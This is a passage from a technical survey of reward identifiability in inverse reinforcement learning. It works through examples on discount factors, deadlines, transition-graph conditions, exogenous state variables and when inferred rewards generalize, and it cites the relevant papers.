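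For example, suppose the next state is s + a plus noise, the learner already knows the quadratic coefficients, and the true linear coefficients are 1 for the state and 0 for the action. An agent with γ = 0 cannot change its current state, so its behavior reveals the action's coefficient but not the state's, and every pair (x, 0) fits. An agent with γ = 0.5 behaves the same way under every pair (1 + t, −t), because a larger reward for high states offsets a larger penalty on the actions that lead there. Only the true pair, (1, 0), fits both agents' behavior.

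Lines that are not parallel share at most one point. If the agents have the same quadratic reward, the true coefficients lie on both lines, so the lines share exactly one point.

### When the learner does not know the discount factors

All these results assume that the learner knows both discount factors. The learner cannot infer an agent's discount factor from a single policy, because some reward fits that policy whatever discount factor the learner assumes. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025), most applied work in economics fixes the discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values.

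A learner that assumes a wrong discount factor may not detect the error. In the two-state world, suppose the learner knows that the first demonstrator has γ = 0 but believes that the second has γ = 0.8 instead of 0.5. The learner still infers the correct reward differences within each state from the first demonstrator. But dividing 0.348 by 0.8 gives a value difference of 0.435 instead of 0.697, and the inferred reward is 0.74 for staying in state 1, −0.26 for leaving it and 0 for both actions in state 2. This reward reproduces both policies under the assumed discount factors. It also passes the consistency check, because the sum of the log-odds does not depend on γ.

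The error appears in the learner's predictions. An agent with the true reward and γ = 0.8 stays with probability 0.832 in state 1 and 0.355 in state 2. Using the inferred reward, the learner predicts 0.794 and 0.414, which are the probabilities for the demonstrator with γ = 0.5. Watching more agents in this world would not help, since each one adds one new number and one more unknown discount factor.

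Yao and colleagues analyze the general problem for rewards that depend only on the state the agent reaches. With K demonstrators and K assumed discount factors, they have one equation for each demonstrator, state and action, or K|S||A| in total. The unknowns are the reward of each state and one value function per demonstrator, which makes (K + 1)|S|. If the equations contradict each other, no reward fits, and the learner knows that something is wrong. If they are consistent and have rank (K + 1)|S| − 1, exactly one reward fits up to a constant, but under wrong discount factors it need not be the true one. Each additional demonstrator adds |S||A| equations but only |S| unknowns, so contradictions should become more common as the number of demonstrators grows. (The equations are not always independent, which is why the two-state world gains nothing.)

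Yao and colleagues checked this in three small simulated worlds, trying every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In the toy world, the agent can collect a reward of 10 almost at once, or first try for a reward of 6 or 7 on the way to the 10, with a higher risk of delay. In the big-small world, it chooses between a reward of 2 nearby and one of 20 farther away. In the cliff world, it can reach a reward of 20 sooner by risking a fall, which carries a penalty of 10. In all three worlds, with three soft-optimal demonstrators, a single reward function fitted all the policies only at the true discount factors.

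With only two demonstrators in the toy world, a unique reward fitted at every pair of discount factors tested. The researchers measured each inferred reward's generalization error, which is the share of the achievable value that an agent loses by optimizing that reward, averaged over 100 random variations of the environment and discount factor. About 40% of the rewards had an error above 0.5.

### Algorithms that search for both

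Yao and colleagues then built two algorithms to infer the reward and the discount factors together. Both guess a set of discount factors, find the best reward for that guess and score the result. They choose each new guess by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the earlier scores. The algorithms used at most 100 guesses in their tests, while a grid of discount factors for three demonstrators in steps of 0.01 has about a million points.

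The version for strictly optimal demonstrators solves a linear program for each guess. The program finds a reward that maximizes the smallest advantage of a demonstrator's action over the alternatives, counting only the comparisons in which some reward can make that advantage positive, and it penalizes large rewards. The paper uses this design because a simpler objective, the sum of the advantages over all demonstrators and states, failed in the toy world, where it assigned the discount factors 0, 1 and 1 to three demonstrators who behaved differently and produced a reward with a generalization error of 0.213.

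The version for soft-optimal demonstrators looks for the most random policies that visit states as often as the demonstrators do, with later visits discounted. For given discount factors, an exact solution exists only if a single reward fits all the policies, so the algorithm searches for discount factors for which one exists. When the discount factors are unknown, the more common approach of maximizing the discounted log-likelihood of the observed choices can favor a smaller discount factor even if it fits worse, because log-likelihoods are negative and a smaller factor shrinks the later ones.

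The table shows the results with three demonstrators in each world.

| World | True discount factors (soft-optimal) | Learned discount factors (soft-optimal) | Generalization error, soft-optimal version | Generalization error, strictly optimal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.009 |
| Big-small | 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
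| Cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(For the big-small world, Yao and colleagues give the smallest true value as 0.1 in one place and 0 in another.)

The algorithm ranks the demonstrators correctly by patience, but nearly all its estimates are too high, by as much as 0.32. Only the true values worked in the grid search, but that search required an exact fit. The algorithm accepts any solution that matches the demonstrators' visits within a tolerance, and many wrong discount factors come close enough. So approximate policies may not determine the discount factors, even in a world where three exact policies do.

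Strictly optimal demonstrators reveal even less about patience, because a range of discount factors produces the same policy. In the toy world, any value below about 0.43 makes the agent go straight for the 10. The learned rewards still had low generalization errors, so an inferred reward can be useful even when the discount factors are only roughly right.

### Restrictions on the reward

Economists often infer an agent's patience by restricting the reward instead of adding demonstrators. For example, they may assume that two state-action pairs earn the same reward but lead to different futures, which is called an exclusion restriction. The learner can then attribute differences in behavior to the futures, and the size of these differences in behavior depends on the discount factor.

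The demonstrator with γ = 0.5 in the two-state world illustrates this. Suppose the learner knows that only staying in state 1 can earn a nonzero reward, but not the size of that reward or the discount factor. The log-odds in state 2 give γD = 0.348. Moving earns 0 in both states, so equating the two formulas for that reward gives (1 + γ)D = 1.045. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives D = 0.697, so γ = 0.5 and the reward for staying in state 1 is 1.

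In larger environments the equation for γ can have several solutions. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that an exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set, which may contain more than one value. Hao and colleagues extend the approach to assumptions that economic theory often supplies, such as that a payoff rises with a price or has diminishing returns. Equality restrictions lead to polynomials in the discount factor, of degree at most the number of states, while inequality restrictions give bounds. With enough such restrictions, the learner need not fix the reward of an anchor action.

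Hao and colleagues apply this to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Assuming that payoffs increase with market profitability, they estimate a yearly discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848 for one group of fields, where farmers plant corn after corn about 40% of the time. This is below the usual range of 0.9 to 0.99. The estimate does not require a second demonstrator, but it depends on the assumption about payoffs and on a statistical division of the fields into types.

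People also may not have a single, constant discount factor. Someone with present bias applies an extra discount to everything after the present, which adds a second unknown. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the learner then needs at least two exclusion restrictions.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, go further and let foresight vary between situations. They fit one reward for all participants and several policies, each of which adds up this reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of later reward. A separate model assigns each state a probability for each planning depth. They tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway.

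On episodes held out of training, the method predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers'. A standard IRL method that assumes unlimited foresight predicted 54.9% and 62.9%. A model that imitates behavior without inferring a reward did better than both, predicting 68.9% and 79.4%.

These results support the view that foresight varies, but they do not show that the inferred reward is correct. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, and the method selects among equivalent rewards by setting the shaping term to zero. The inferred depths are also uncertain. On the highway task, estimates of how much planning depth changes near another car had a reproducibility of only 0.17 to 0.28 across separate training runs.

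## Graph conditions on the environment

A single demonstrator can supply the variation that a learner otherwise gets from two if it makes a fixed number of decisions, called the horizon, because it chooses differently as time runs out. Watching many complete episodes is then like watching several agents that share a reward but have different amounts of time left. Whether their choices determine the reward depends on which states can follow which. In a deterministic environment, where each action has a single possible outcome, the learner can check this from a graph of the possible transitions before observing any behavior.

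### What a deadline adds

Suppose the agent in the two-state world has a deadline and receives no reward after its last decision. As before, staying in state 1 gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, λ is 1 and γ is 0.5.

| Decisions left | Probability of staying in state 1 | Probability of staying in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.788 | 0.423 |
| 3 | 0.793 | 0.415 |
| No deadline | 0.794 | 0.414 |

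With one decision left, the agent acts like the demonstrator with γ = 0, so its log-odds of staying, 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, equal the reward differences between staying and leaving. With two decisions left, its log-odds of staying in state 1 rise to 1.310. The extra 0.310 is γ times the value of state 1 minus that of state 2 with one decision left, so this difference in value is 0.620.

The value of a state with one decision left is also r(s,a) − log π(a|s) for either action, with π taken from the first row. For staying, this gives r(1,stay) + 0.313 in state 1 and r(2,stay) + 0.693 in state 2. The first exceeds the second by 0.620 only if r(1,stay) − r(2,stay) is 1, which is the true difference.

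Most of this information comes from the last few decisions. With three decisions left, the agent already behaves almost as if it had no deadline, so records from the middle of long episodes add little. Cao and colleagues also point out that the policy now depends on the time as well as the state, so the learner needs many short episodes where one long record used to be enough.

The learner must also know the terminal reward, which the agent receives for its final state. Adding a shaping term with potential Φ to the reward at every step, and Φ itself to the terminal reward, raises the value of each state s by Φ(s) at all times but doesn't change the agent's choices. So if the terminal reward is unknown, the reward again has one undetermined number for each state.

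### From whole trajectories to single rewards

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study deterministic environments with deadlines and distinguish two levels of success. Under weak identification, the learner knows the total reward of every possible trajectory, up to one constant for each starting state. Under strong identification, the standard used so far, it knows the reward of every state and action up to a single constant.

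Weak identification comes free when the environment is deterministic and the starting state is fixed. If s' is the one state that follows s and a, the logarithmic equation for the policy at time t is

λ log πₜ(a|s) = r(s,a) + γVₜ₊₁(s') − Vₜ(s).

Multiply it by γᵗ and add up the equations along a trajectory. With no terminal reward, all the values cancel except the first:

λ Σ γᵗ log πₜ(aₜ|sₜ) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) − V₀(s₀).

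The learner can observe the left side, so it knows each trajectory's total reward up to the constant V₀(s₀). Kim and colleagues prove that this works for every horizon. (They do not discount the entropy, so in their version the probability of a trajectory is simply proportional to the exponential of its total reward.)

Whether the totals determine the individual rewards is a question about a matrix with one row for each trajectory and one column for each state-action pair. Each entry counts how often the trajectory uses the pair. For two decisions starting in state 1 of the two-state world, with γ = 1, which a deadline allows because the sums are finite, the matrix is:

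| Choices | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay, move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Move, stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move, move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are linearly independent, so the four totals determine the four rewards. If the learner's totals are all too high by c, each inferred reward is too high by c/2. This is the usual constant shift, which does not change the optimal policy.

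Random transitions break the cancellation, because the equation then contains the average value of the possible next states instead of the value of the state that occurs. Kim and colleagues warn against a common formula for this case, which makes each trajectory's probability proportional to the probability of its transitions times the exponential of its total reward. In their counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state gives 10 more reward than the others. The formula assigns much higher probability to trajectories through that state, but the agent can't steer toward it, so it chooses all actions equally often. It would do the same if all states gave the same reward. Since these two rewards give different totals to the same trajectories, the environment isn't even weakly identifiable.

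### Coverability and aperiodicity

Kim and colleagues draw a domain graph to find out when the totals determine the individual rewards. Each vertex is a state-action pair, and an arrow runs from (s,a) to (s',a') if taking action a in state s can lead to s'. A trajectory is then a path along the arrows. The graph is coverable if there is a starting vertex from which the agent can reach any vertex in exactly t steps, where t is the same for every vertex.

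Their main theorem applies to weakly identifiable environments in which the agent can get from any vertex to any other. If the graph is not coverable, no horizon gives strong identification. If it is coverable in t steps, any trajectory of at least 2t steps, or 2t + 1 decisions, is long enough for strong identification. The two-state world is coverable in two steps, so the theorem guarantees strong identification with five decisions, although the matrix above shows that two are enough.

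In these graphs, coverability is equivalent to aperiodicity. A graph is periodic if some whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle, and aperiodic otherwise. For example, an agent that can travel around cycles of lengths 2 and 3 can use up any number of steps from 2 upward before heading to its destination, so it can make all its paths the same length. In a periodic graph, the vertices fall into groups that the agent visits in a fixed rotation. Raising all the rewards in one group equally adds the same amount to the return of every trajectory from a given start, so the change cannot be detected from the agent's choices.

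A single action that leaves the state unchanged is a cycle of length 1 and makes such a graph aperiodic. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a maze in which the mouse can stay in place for a neuroscientist who wants to learn how much mice value cheese or the scent of a female and how much they avoid traps. This helps only if the mouse acts as though it knows when the trial will end, because the theorem relies on the deadline to separate immediate from later rewards.

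An algorithm that Eric Denardo published in 1977 tests for aperiodicity by finding the largest number that divides the length of every cycle. The graph is aperiodic if that number is 1. The test takes little computation, because the time and memory it needs grow in proportion to the number of arrows. A 100-square grid with four moves has 400 vertices and 1,600 arrows.

When some vertices cannot reach others, Kim and colleagues test coverability directly. For a graph with n vertices, they raise its transition matrix to the power n² and check the rows of the starting vertices for zeros. This takes time proportional to n³ log n and memory proportional to n². A coverable graph is identifiable at some horizon, but a graph that is not coverable may be identifiable too, since coverability is no longer necessary.

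### Counting visits to states

Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and to any known terminal reward. They start from the last decision, which reveals the reward differences between actions in each state. This reduces the unknowns from |S||A| to |S|, namely the value v(s) of each state with one decision to go.

The logarithmic equation holds for every action, including ones the agent rarely takes. The learner can therefore pick any fixed sequence of actions and apply the equation from the start to the deadline. The result is

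V₀(s₀) = Σ N(s) v(s) + a known number,

where N(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s under that sequence. Each sequence gives one linear equation for v. The environment has full action-rank if |S| of the visit vectors N are linearly independent. It has full access if the agent can be in any of the states when it makes its last decision.

Their Theorem 4 states that, with full access, the policy determines a time-independent reward up to a constant if and only if the environment has full action-rank. The constant remains because V₀(s₀) is unknown, and changing it shifts every v(s) equally, since all the visit vectors have the same total.

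In an environment with three states, the agent can move from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The agent starts in A, the discount factor γ is 1, and the horizon is 7. Three possible trajectories visit the states as follows.

| Trajectory | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

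The matrix of these counts has determinant −7, so the visit vectors are linearly independent and the agent's choices determine v(A), v(B) and v(C) up to the constant.

Suppose that, in a deterministic environment, the starting state lies on two cycles with coprime lengths R and R', and the agent can reach every state within d steps. Then every horizon of at least d + RR' is long enough. Here the cycles A, B, A and A, C, B, A have lengths 2 and 3, and d is 1, which gives the horizon of 7.

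The proof begins with the shortest path to each state. The visit vectors of these paths are linearly independent. The agent can make all the paths the same length by going around the cycles first, because every whole number from RR' upward is a sum of copies of R and R'. If the agent can stay in the starting state, d + 1 decisions are enough, which gives the two decisions found for the two-state world.

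The rule gives a sufficient horizon, but not always the shortest one. With four decisions, the agent can finish in any of the three states, so the environment has full access, but every trajectory visits A exactly twice. The learner therefore can't tell how rewards in A compare with those in B and C. With five decisions, the trajectories A, B, A, B, A; A, B, A, C, B; and A, C, B, A, C give the visit counts (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2). The matrix with these rows has determinant 5, so five decisions determine the reward.

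The same rule applies to random transitions if the agent has enough control over them. From every state, there must be as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as there are possible next states. Weighted combinations of these probabilities then reproduce every deterministic transition, and the visit vectors span the same space as in a deterministic environment. The condition fails in the uniformly random environment because all actions have the same next-state probabilities.

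### A faster test for random environments

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With four actions and 15 decisions, about 268 million sequences can produce different visit vectors. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) avoid listing them by writing down the logarithmic equation for every state, action and time that the agent can reach, with both the reward and the values as unknowns. Solving this system with zero on the right side gives every reward change that preserves the policy. The environment is strongly identifiable exactly when the only such changes are constants.

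For a 5-by-5 grid with four actions and 15 decisions, the system has at most 1,500 equations in 475 unknowns, and the computation needed for the test grows polynomially. The method also works with random transitions, even for weak identification, which Kim and colleagues could verify only in deterministic environments. Testing weak identification still takes a lot of computation, because it involves checking trajectories one by one.

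Shehab and colleagues applied the test to a grid in which each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighboring cell or leaves it in place. The reward was identifiable from any starting cell. An inner cell has five possible next cells but only four actions, so the grid does not meet Cao and colleagues' condition on actions for random transitions. That condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for identifying the reward.

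The grid lost strong identification when the agent had no chance of staying in place. Two other versions also lacked it. In one, the agent started inside a strip of cells that it could leave but not re-enter. In the other, a wall forced it to begin by traveling up the left column. In both, the rewards in the strip or column could change without affecting the policy.

Prior knowledge about the reward can make it identifiable even in such an environment. In the grid with the wall, the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to two landmarks, a burger restaurant and a charging station. The policy then determined the reward up to a constant for all four placements of the landmarks they tried, and exactly for three of them. The constant can remain undetermined if, for example, the landmarks are in opposite corners, because the two distances then add up to the same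 number in every cell.

The available trajectories also limit what can be learned from other kinds of evidence. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) considers a teacher who gives a learner feedback about a feature-based reward. Even unlimited feedback in one environment reveals the reward only along the feature differences between feasible trajectories. The paper gives an example of two environments where a learner can discover everything in the first that it can in the second, and more. A learner taught only in the second may therefore choose badly in the first.

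### Rewards that change before the deadline

A deadline helps identify the reward because the reward is the same at every step. If the reward can differ between steps, each further step adds one unknown value per state, and adding a shaping term that changes over time fits the policy equally well. The one-environment result in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also covers rewards that differ between steps.

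*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) instead assumes that the reward changes rarely, and searches for the reward with the fewest switches. The algorithm starts at the deadline and works backward. It finds the longest final period that a single reward can explain, marks a switch at its start, and repeats this for the time before it. Each check solves a system of linear equations, and the search takes polynomial time.

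The choice of reward for a later period does not affect how far back the next period can reach. A different value at the end of a period only requires adding the same shaping term at each step within it. (The published proof changes the reward only at the last step, which would itself create a switch, but adding the term throughout the period fixes this.)

The algorithm always finds the smallest number of switches, but the rewards it finds may not be unique. If the true reward switches just before the last decision, the learner can identify only the reward differences within each state for the final period. It doesn't know the values at the start of that period, so the terminal reward for the earlier period is effectively unknown.

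### Linked states

Even without a deadline, one policy determines a state-only reward if constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected next value does not depend on the action. This condition, from Cao and colleagues, also has a graph version. That version goes back to *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which Fu, Luo and Levine looked for rewards that stay valid when the transition law changes.

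Fu, Luo and Levine call two states linked if some state can lead to both of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. They argue that if all states are linked, the learner can recover a state-only reward up to a constant. To prove this, they compare the true reward with another one that explains the same policy, and conclude that the difference f between the two value functions must be equal in all states that can follow a given state. Since all states are linked, f is then constant everywhere.

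That step is valid when transitions are deterministic, because each action then leads to one next state and all actions in a state must give the same f. When transitions are random, only the averages of f have to agree. Suppose that in each of three states the agent chooses between going to state 2 for certain and a fair coin flip between states 1 and 3. All the states are linked, but if states 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, both actions have an expected reward of 1. The agent then chooses them equally often, just as it would if every state had the same reward.

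Cao and colleagues also point out that the original definition does not specify the role of actions. If the agent has only one action and it can lead anywhere, all states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so its behavior reveals nothing. Their corrected theorem also assumes that either transitions are deterministic or, as in the finite-horizon result, the agent has as many independent actions in each state as possible next states. Under that assumption, one policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. They call such an environment reward-decomposable.

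Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different repair. They average the transition matrix over the agent's choices to get a matrix P, and require P − I to have rank |S| − 1. In their example, states 1 and 3 lead only to themselves, while state 2 leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3. The states are all linked, but P − I has rank 1, so they conclude that the reward cannot be recovered.

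But averaging over actions removes information that the learner needs. If the agent in state 2 has three actions, each leading to a different state with certainty, its choices show how it compares the three states and determine a state-only reward. If it has one action that leads to one of those states at random, its choices determine nothing. P is the same in both cases. The uniformly random environment also passes the test based on P, even though its agent reveals nothing about a state-only reward. Cao and colleagues' condition, which applies to individual actions, handles all these cases correctly.

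### Links, discount factors and alternation

The same links determine whether two discount factors are enough to identify a reward that may depend on the action, because the rank condition from Rolland and colleagues is equivalent to the condition for a state-only reward. In a deterministic environment, two demonstrators with different known discount factors therefore identify the reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked.

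With deterministic transitions, each row of the matrix in the rank condition has a 1 for the state that one action leads to and a −1 for the state that another leads to, or only zeros if they lead to the same state. A function of the state satisfies the resulting equations if it is constant within each group of linked states. The rank is therefore |S| minus the number of groups. With three groups, for example, two discount factors leave two free numbers besides the constant.

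In the three-state example, state A leads to both B and C, which links B and C. Nothing links A to either of them, because B leads only to A, and C leads only to B. Two demonstrators without deadlines and with different discount factors therefore leave one free number in the reward besides the constant. A third discount factor removes it, because a non-constant change to the reward preserves the policy only at discount factors that solve a certain quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. One demonstrator with a deadline of five decisions is also enough, so an environment can fail the test for two discount factors and still pass the one for a deadline. In a deterministic environment where every state can reach every other, passing the test for two discount factors guarantees passing the one for a deadline, because linking all the states also makes the graph aperiodic.

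Both tests fail when the environment strictly alternates between two halves. Suppose the agent can move from state 1 or 2 to either 3 or 4, and from 3 or 4 to either 1 or 2. States 1 and 2 are linked, as are 3 and 4, but no link joins the halves. Adding 10 to every reward in states 1 and 2 adds 10 + 10γ² + 10γ⁴ + … to every trajectory that starts there, and 10γ + 10γ³ + … to every trajectory that starts in state 3 or 4. The agent spends every other step in each half whatever it does, so its choices stay the same for every discount factor and every deadline. The learner can therefore compare the rewards of states 1 and 2 with each other but not with those of states 3 and 4.

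A grid can alternate in the same way. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one colored like a checkerboard, in which every action moves the agent to an adjacent cell. Each move takes the agent to a cell of the other color, so only cells of the same color are linked. Adding a "stay" action links all the cells, as does a border that leaves the agent in place when it tries to walk off the grid. The primer also notes that its authors could not determine whether all states are linked in standard benchmarks such as Atari games or the simulated robots of MuJoCo.

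Adding demonstrators does not help if all their environments make them alternate between the same two halves of the states. But a demonstrator that shares the reward and can sometimes stay in place reveals the added 10. When it can either stay in state 1 or leave for state 3, the extra reward makes staying more attractive, which changes its choice probabilities.

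## What no number of demonstrators can reveal, and when prediction still works

The half that the agent occupies in the alternating environment is an exogenous variable, a part of the state that evolves on its own. Other examples are the weather and, for a small trader, the price of a stock. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains such a variable, no number of demonstrators identifies an unrestricted reward up to a constant. This holds even if the variable affects everything else in the state and its probabilities differ between the demonstrators' environments.

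### Rewards for things the agent cannot change

Suppose a commuter chooses every morning between cycling and taking the bus, and each day's rain is independent of the day before. If we add 4 to the reward on every rainy day, for both choices, the commuter behaves as before, because neither choice affects the chance of rain. Watching the same commuter in a wetter town doesn't reveal the extra 4 either.

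The proof works for any function f of the exogenous variable alone. In environment i, let Φᵢ be the expected discounted total of f from now on. The agent's actions do not affect this total, so Φᵢ also depends only on the exogenous variable, and

f(s) = Φᵢ(s) − γᵢ Σ Tᵢ(s'|s,a) Φᵢ(s') for every action a.

This makes f a shaping term in environment i. The same argument applies to every environment where the variable is exogenous, so f lies in the ambiguity space of each one.

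If the commuter has γ = 0.5 and lives in a town where it rains on a quarter of days, Φ is 5 on rainy days and 1 on dry days. Its expected value tomorrow is 2, and subtracting half of that from Φ gives 4 for rain and 0 for dry weather. In a town where it rains on three quarters of days, Φ is 7 on rainy days and 3 on dry days, its expected value is 6, and the result is again 4 and 0.

If the exogenous variable takes m values, at least m − 1 numbers besides the constant remain undetermined. The learner can still compare rewards at the same value of the variable. It can find out how much the commuter prefers the bus to the bicycle in the rain, and whether this preference is stronger than on dry days, but not whether the commuter likes rain.

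A deadline does not help, because the agent cannot control the total of f up to the deadline either. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for an agent with a known reward and a deadline. If the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on exogenous variables and a remainder, a policy optimal for the remainder is optimal for the whole reward.

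### When the loss matters

The missing numbers don't affect predictions as long as the variable stays exogenous. Any reward that differs from the true one only by a function of the weather predicts the commuter's choices correctly in any climate and under any discount factor.

They matter once an agent gains some control over the variable. If the commuter could choose tomorrow's weather, with γ = 0.5, λ = 1 and no other consequences, three rewards that fit the old behavior equally well would lead to different choices. A commuter who is indifferent to rain would choose it half the time. One with the extra 4 for rainy days would choose it 88% of the time, and one with 4 subtracted instead, 12%.

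This can happen without any change in the world. A learner might infer a reward from small traders, who take the price as given, and use it to train a policy for a large fund whose orders move the price. If the inferred reward includes an arbitrary function of the price, the fund will then try to increase that function.

The loss also matters when judging whether a change benefits the agent. If the climate becomes wetter, the learner can predict how often the commuter will cycle, but not whether the commuter will be better off.

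### Restricting the reward to known features

One option is to assume more about the reward. Suppose it is a weighted sum of d known, linearly independent features of the state and action, with only the weights unknown. The learner can then rule out every element of the shared ambiguity space that is not a linear combination of those features.

Theorem 7 of Rolland and colleagues turns this into a rank test. They extend the matrix of the two-demonstrator rank condition with d columns for the features and |S||A| rows, which require any change to the reward to be a combination of features. The matrix then has 2|S| + d columns, and there are two cases:

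- If some combination of the features equals 1 in every state and for every action, two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| + d − 1.
- If no combination does, and the rank is 2|S| + d, they identify the reward exactly, including the constant.

Rolland and colleagues state only that the condition in the second case is sufficient, but it is also necessary. If the rank is lower, some nonzero combination of features lies in both ambiguity spaces, so adding it to the true reward leaves both policies unchanged.

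Two restrictions from the beginning of the report are special cases. A state-only reward is a weighted sum of state indicators, which add up to 1 everywhere, so an additive constant in the reward always remains undetermined. If an anchor action has zero reward in every state, the reward is a weighted sum of indicators for the remaining state-action pairs. No combination of these equals 1 everywhere, and one policy identifies the reward exactly.

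Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for a single demonstrator who also obeys known safety constraints. The learner recovers the reward exactly if no nonzero combination of features is also a combination of shaping terms and safety costs.

Features solve the problem of exogenous variables only if no combination of them depends on the exogenous variable alone. Suppose the commuter's reward has one weight for cycling in the rain and another for taking the bus. One commuter's choices determine both, since the log-odds of taking the bus give the second weight on dry days and the second minus the first on rainy days. If we add rain itself as a third feature, the choices are consistent with any weight on it. The learner in the first version therefore assumed, rather than discovered, that the commuter is indifferent to rain itself.

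This assumption is often reasonable. For example, a firm's reward might depend on its sales, capital and investment. In an investment model that Rolland and colleagues simulate, these three features are enough to identify the reward exactly, even though productivity is exogenous.

Economists even use exogenous variables to identify payoffs. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, study payoffs with two parts. One is a fixed cost that depends on the action and the part of the state the agent controls. The other is an unknown coefficient multiplied by a known quantity, such as the observed return on a crop, which depends on the action and an exogenous market state. They prove that one group's behavior determines the coefficients if the market state takes at least three values and shifts the returns of the actions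 differently enough. The fixed costs remain undetermined, with one free number for each value of the controlled part of the state.

### Predicting behavior without identifying the reward

The other option is to require only correct behavior in a particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues say that two observed environments generalize to a third if every reward that fits the two observed policies also gives the true optimal policy in the third.

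Any reward that fits both policies differs from the true one by an element of the intersection of the ambiguity spaces U₁ and U₂. This difference leaves behavior in the third environment unchanged exactly when it also belongs to U₃. Behavior in the two observed environments therefore predicts behavior in the third if and only if the intersection of U₁ and U₂ lies inside U₃. This condition holds exactly when watching a demonstrator in the third environment would add no information about the reward.

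Theorem 11 states the same condition in terms of rank. The matrix for all three environments must have rank exactly |S| higher than the matrix for the first two. The third environment adds |S| columns, so raising the rank by |S| leaves the difference between the number of columns and the rank unchanged, and therefore the shared ambiguity too.

In the earlier example with three states in a cycle, the first two policies leave a function undetermined. This function has equal values in states 1 and 2 and can have any value in state 3. The policies generalize to an environment where "stay" in state 2 sometimes leads to state 1, because the function has the same value in both states. They do not generalize to one where "stay" in state 1 sometimes leads to state 3. The rank for the first two environments is 4. Adding the third environment raises it to 7 in the first case, as the theorem requires,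 and to 8 in the second.

The same reasoning covers exogenous variables, such as wind. If the observed environments determine the reward up to a function of the wind, the recovered reward generalizes to any environment where the wind remains exogenous, whatever its distribution. Rolland and colleagues confirm this in a simulated windy grid.

With only one observed environment, the condition is much stricter. Both ambiguity spaces have dimension |S|, so one can lie inside the other only if they are equal. Two different environments can still meet this condition. Suppose the observed agent has γ = 0.45, and a new agent has γ = 0.9 but returns to the starting state with probability 1/2 after each step, whatever action it takes. Otherwise it moves as the first agent would. Its actions affect the future only half the time, so its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. It therefore behaves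 like the first agent, and any reward that fits the first agent predicts the second.

Theorem 11 also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate prove that if the reward may also depend on the next state, observing one demonstrator never guarantees the right behavior under a different transition law. For example, if "stay" never slips in the observed environment, the reward for slipping could be anything.

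A new setting may also keep the transition law and change the reward or the available actions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out for which of these changes a single policy is enough to predict behavior.

| Change, with everything else the same | Does one policy predict the new behavior? |
|---|---|
| Known amounts added to the rewards | Yes |
| All rewards multiplied by the same positive number | Yes |
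| One action removed | Yes |
| One action's reward raised by a given percentage | No |
| New transition law or discount factor | Only if the ambiguity space stays the same |

In the first three rows, two rewards that differ by a shaping term before the change still differ by one afterward. Increasing the reward for one action by a percentage scales the shaping term for that action only, so the two rewards generally no longer differ by a shaping term.

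Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the difference with farmland in the United States, where owners decide whether to plant crops and switching between uses is costly. An earlier model by Scott set some of the switching costs to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected that restriction, using resale prices to measure the land's long-run value to its owners. The models with and without the restriction predict the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, which a fertilizer tax might cause.

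### From two discount factors to any other

The earlier result about commuting transition matrices, Corollary 12 of Rolland and colleagues, is a case of such generalization. Two different positive discount factors generalize to every other discount factor if the transition matrix of some action a₀ commutes with all the others. Two discount factors leave a reward change undetermined for each non-constant function u of the state whose expected next value, h, is the same under every action.

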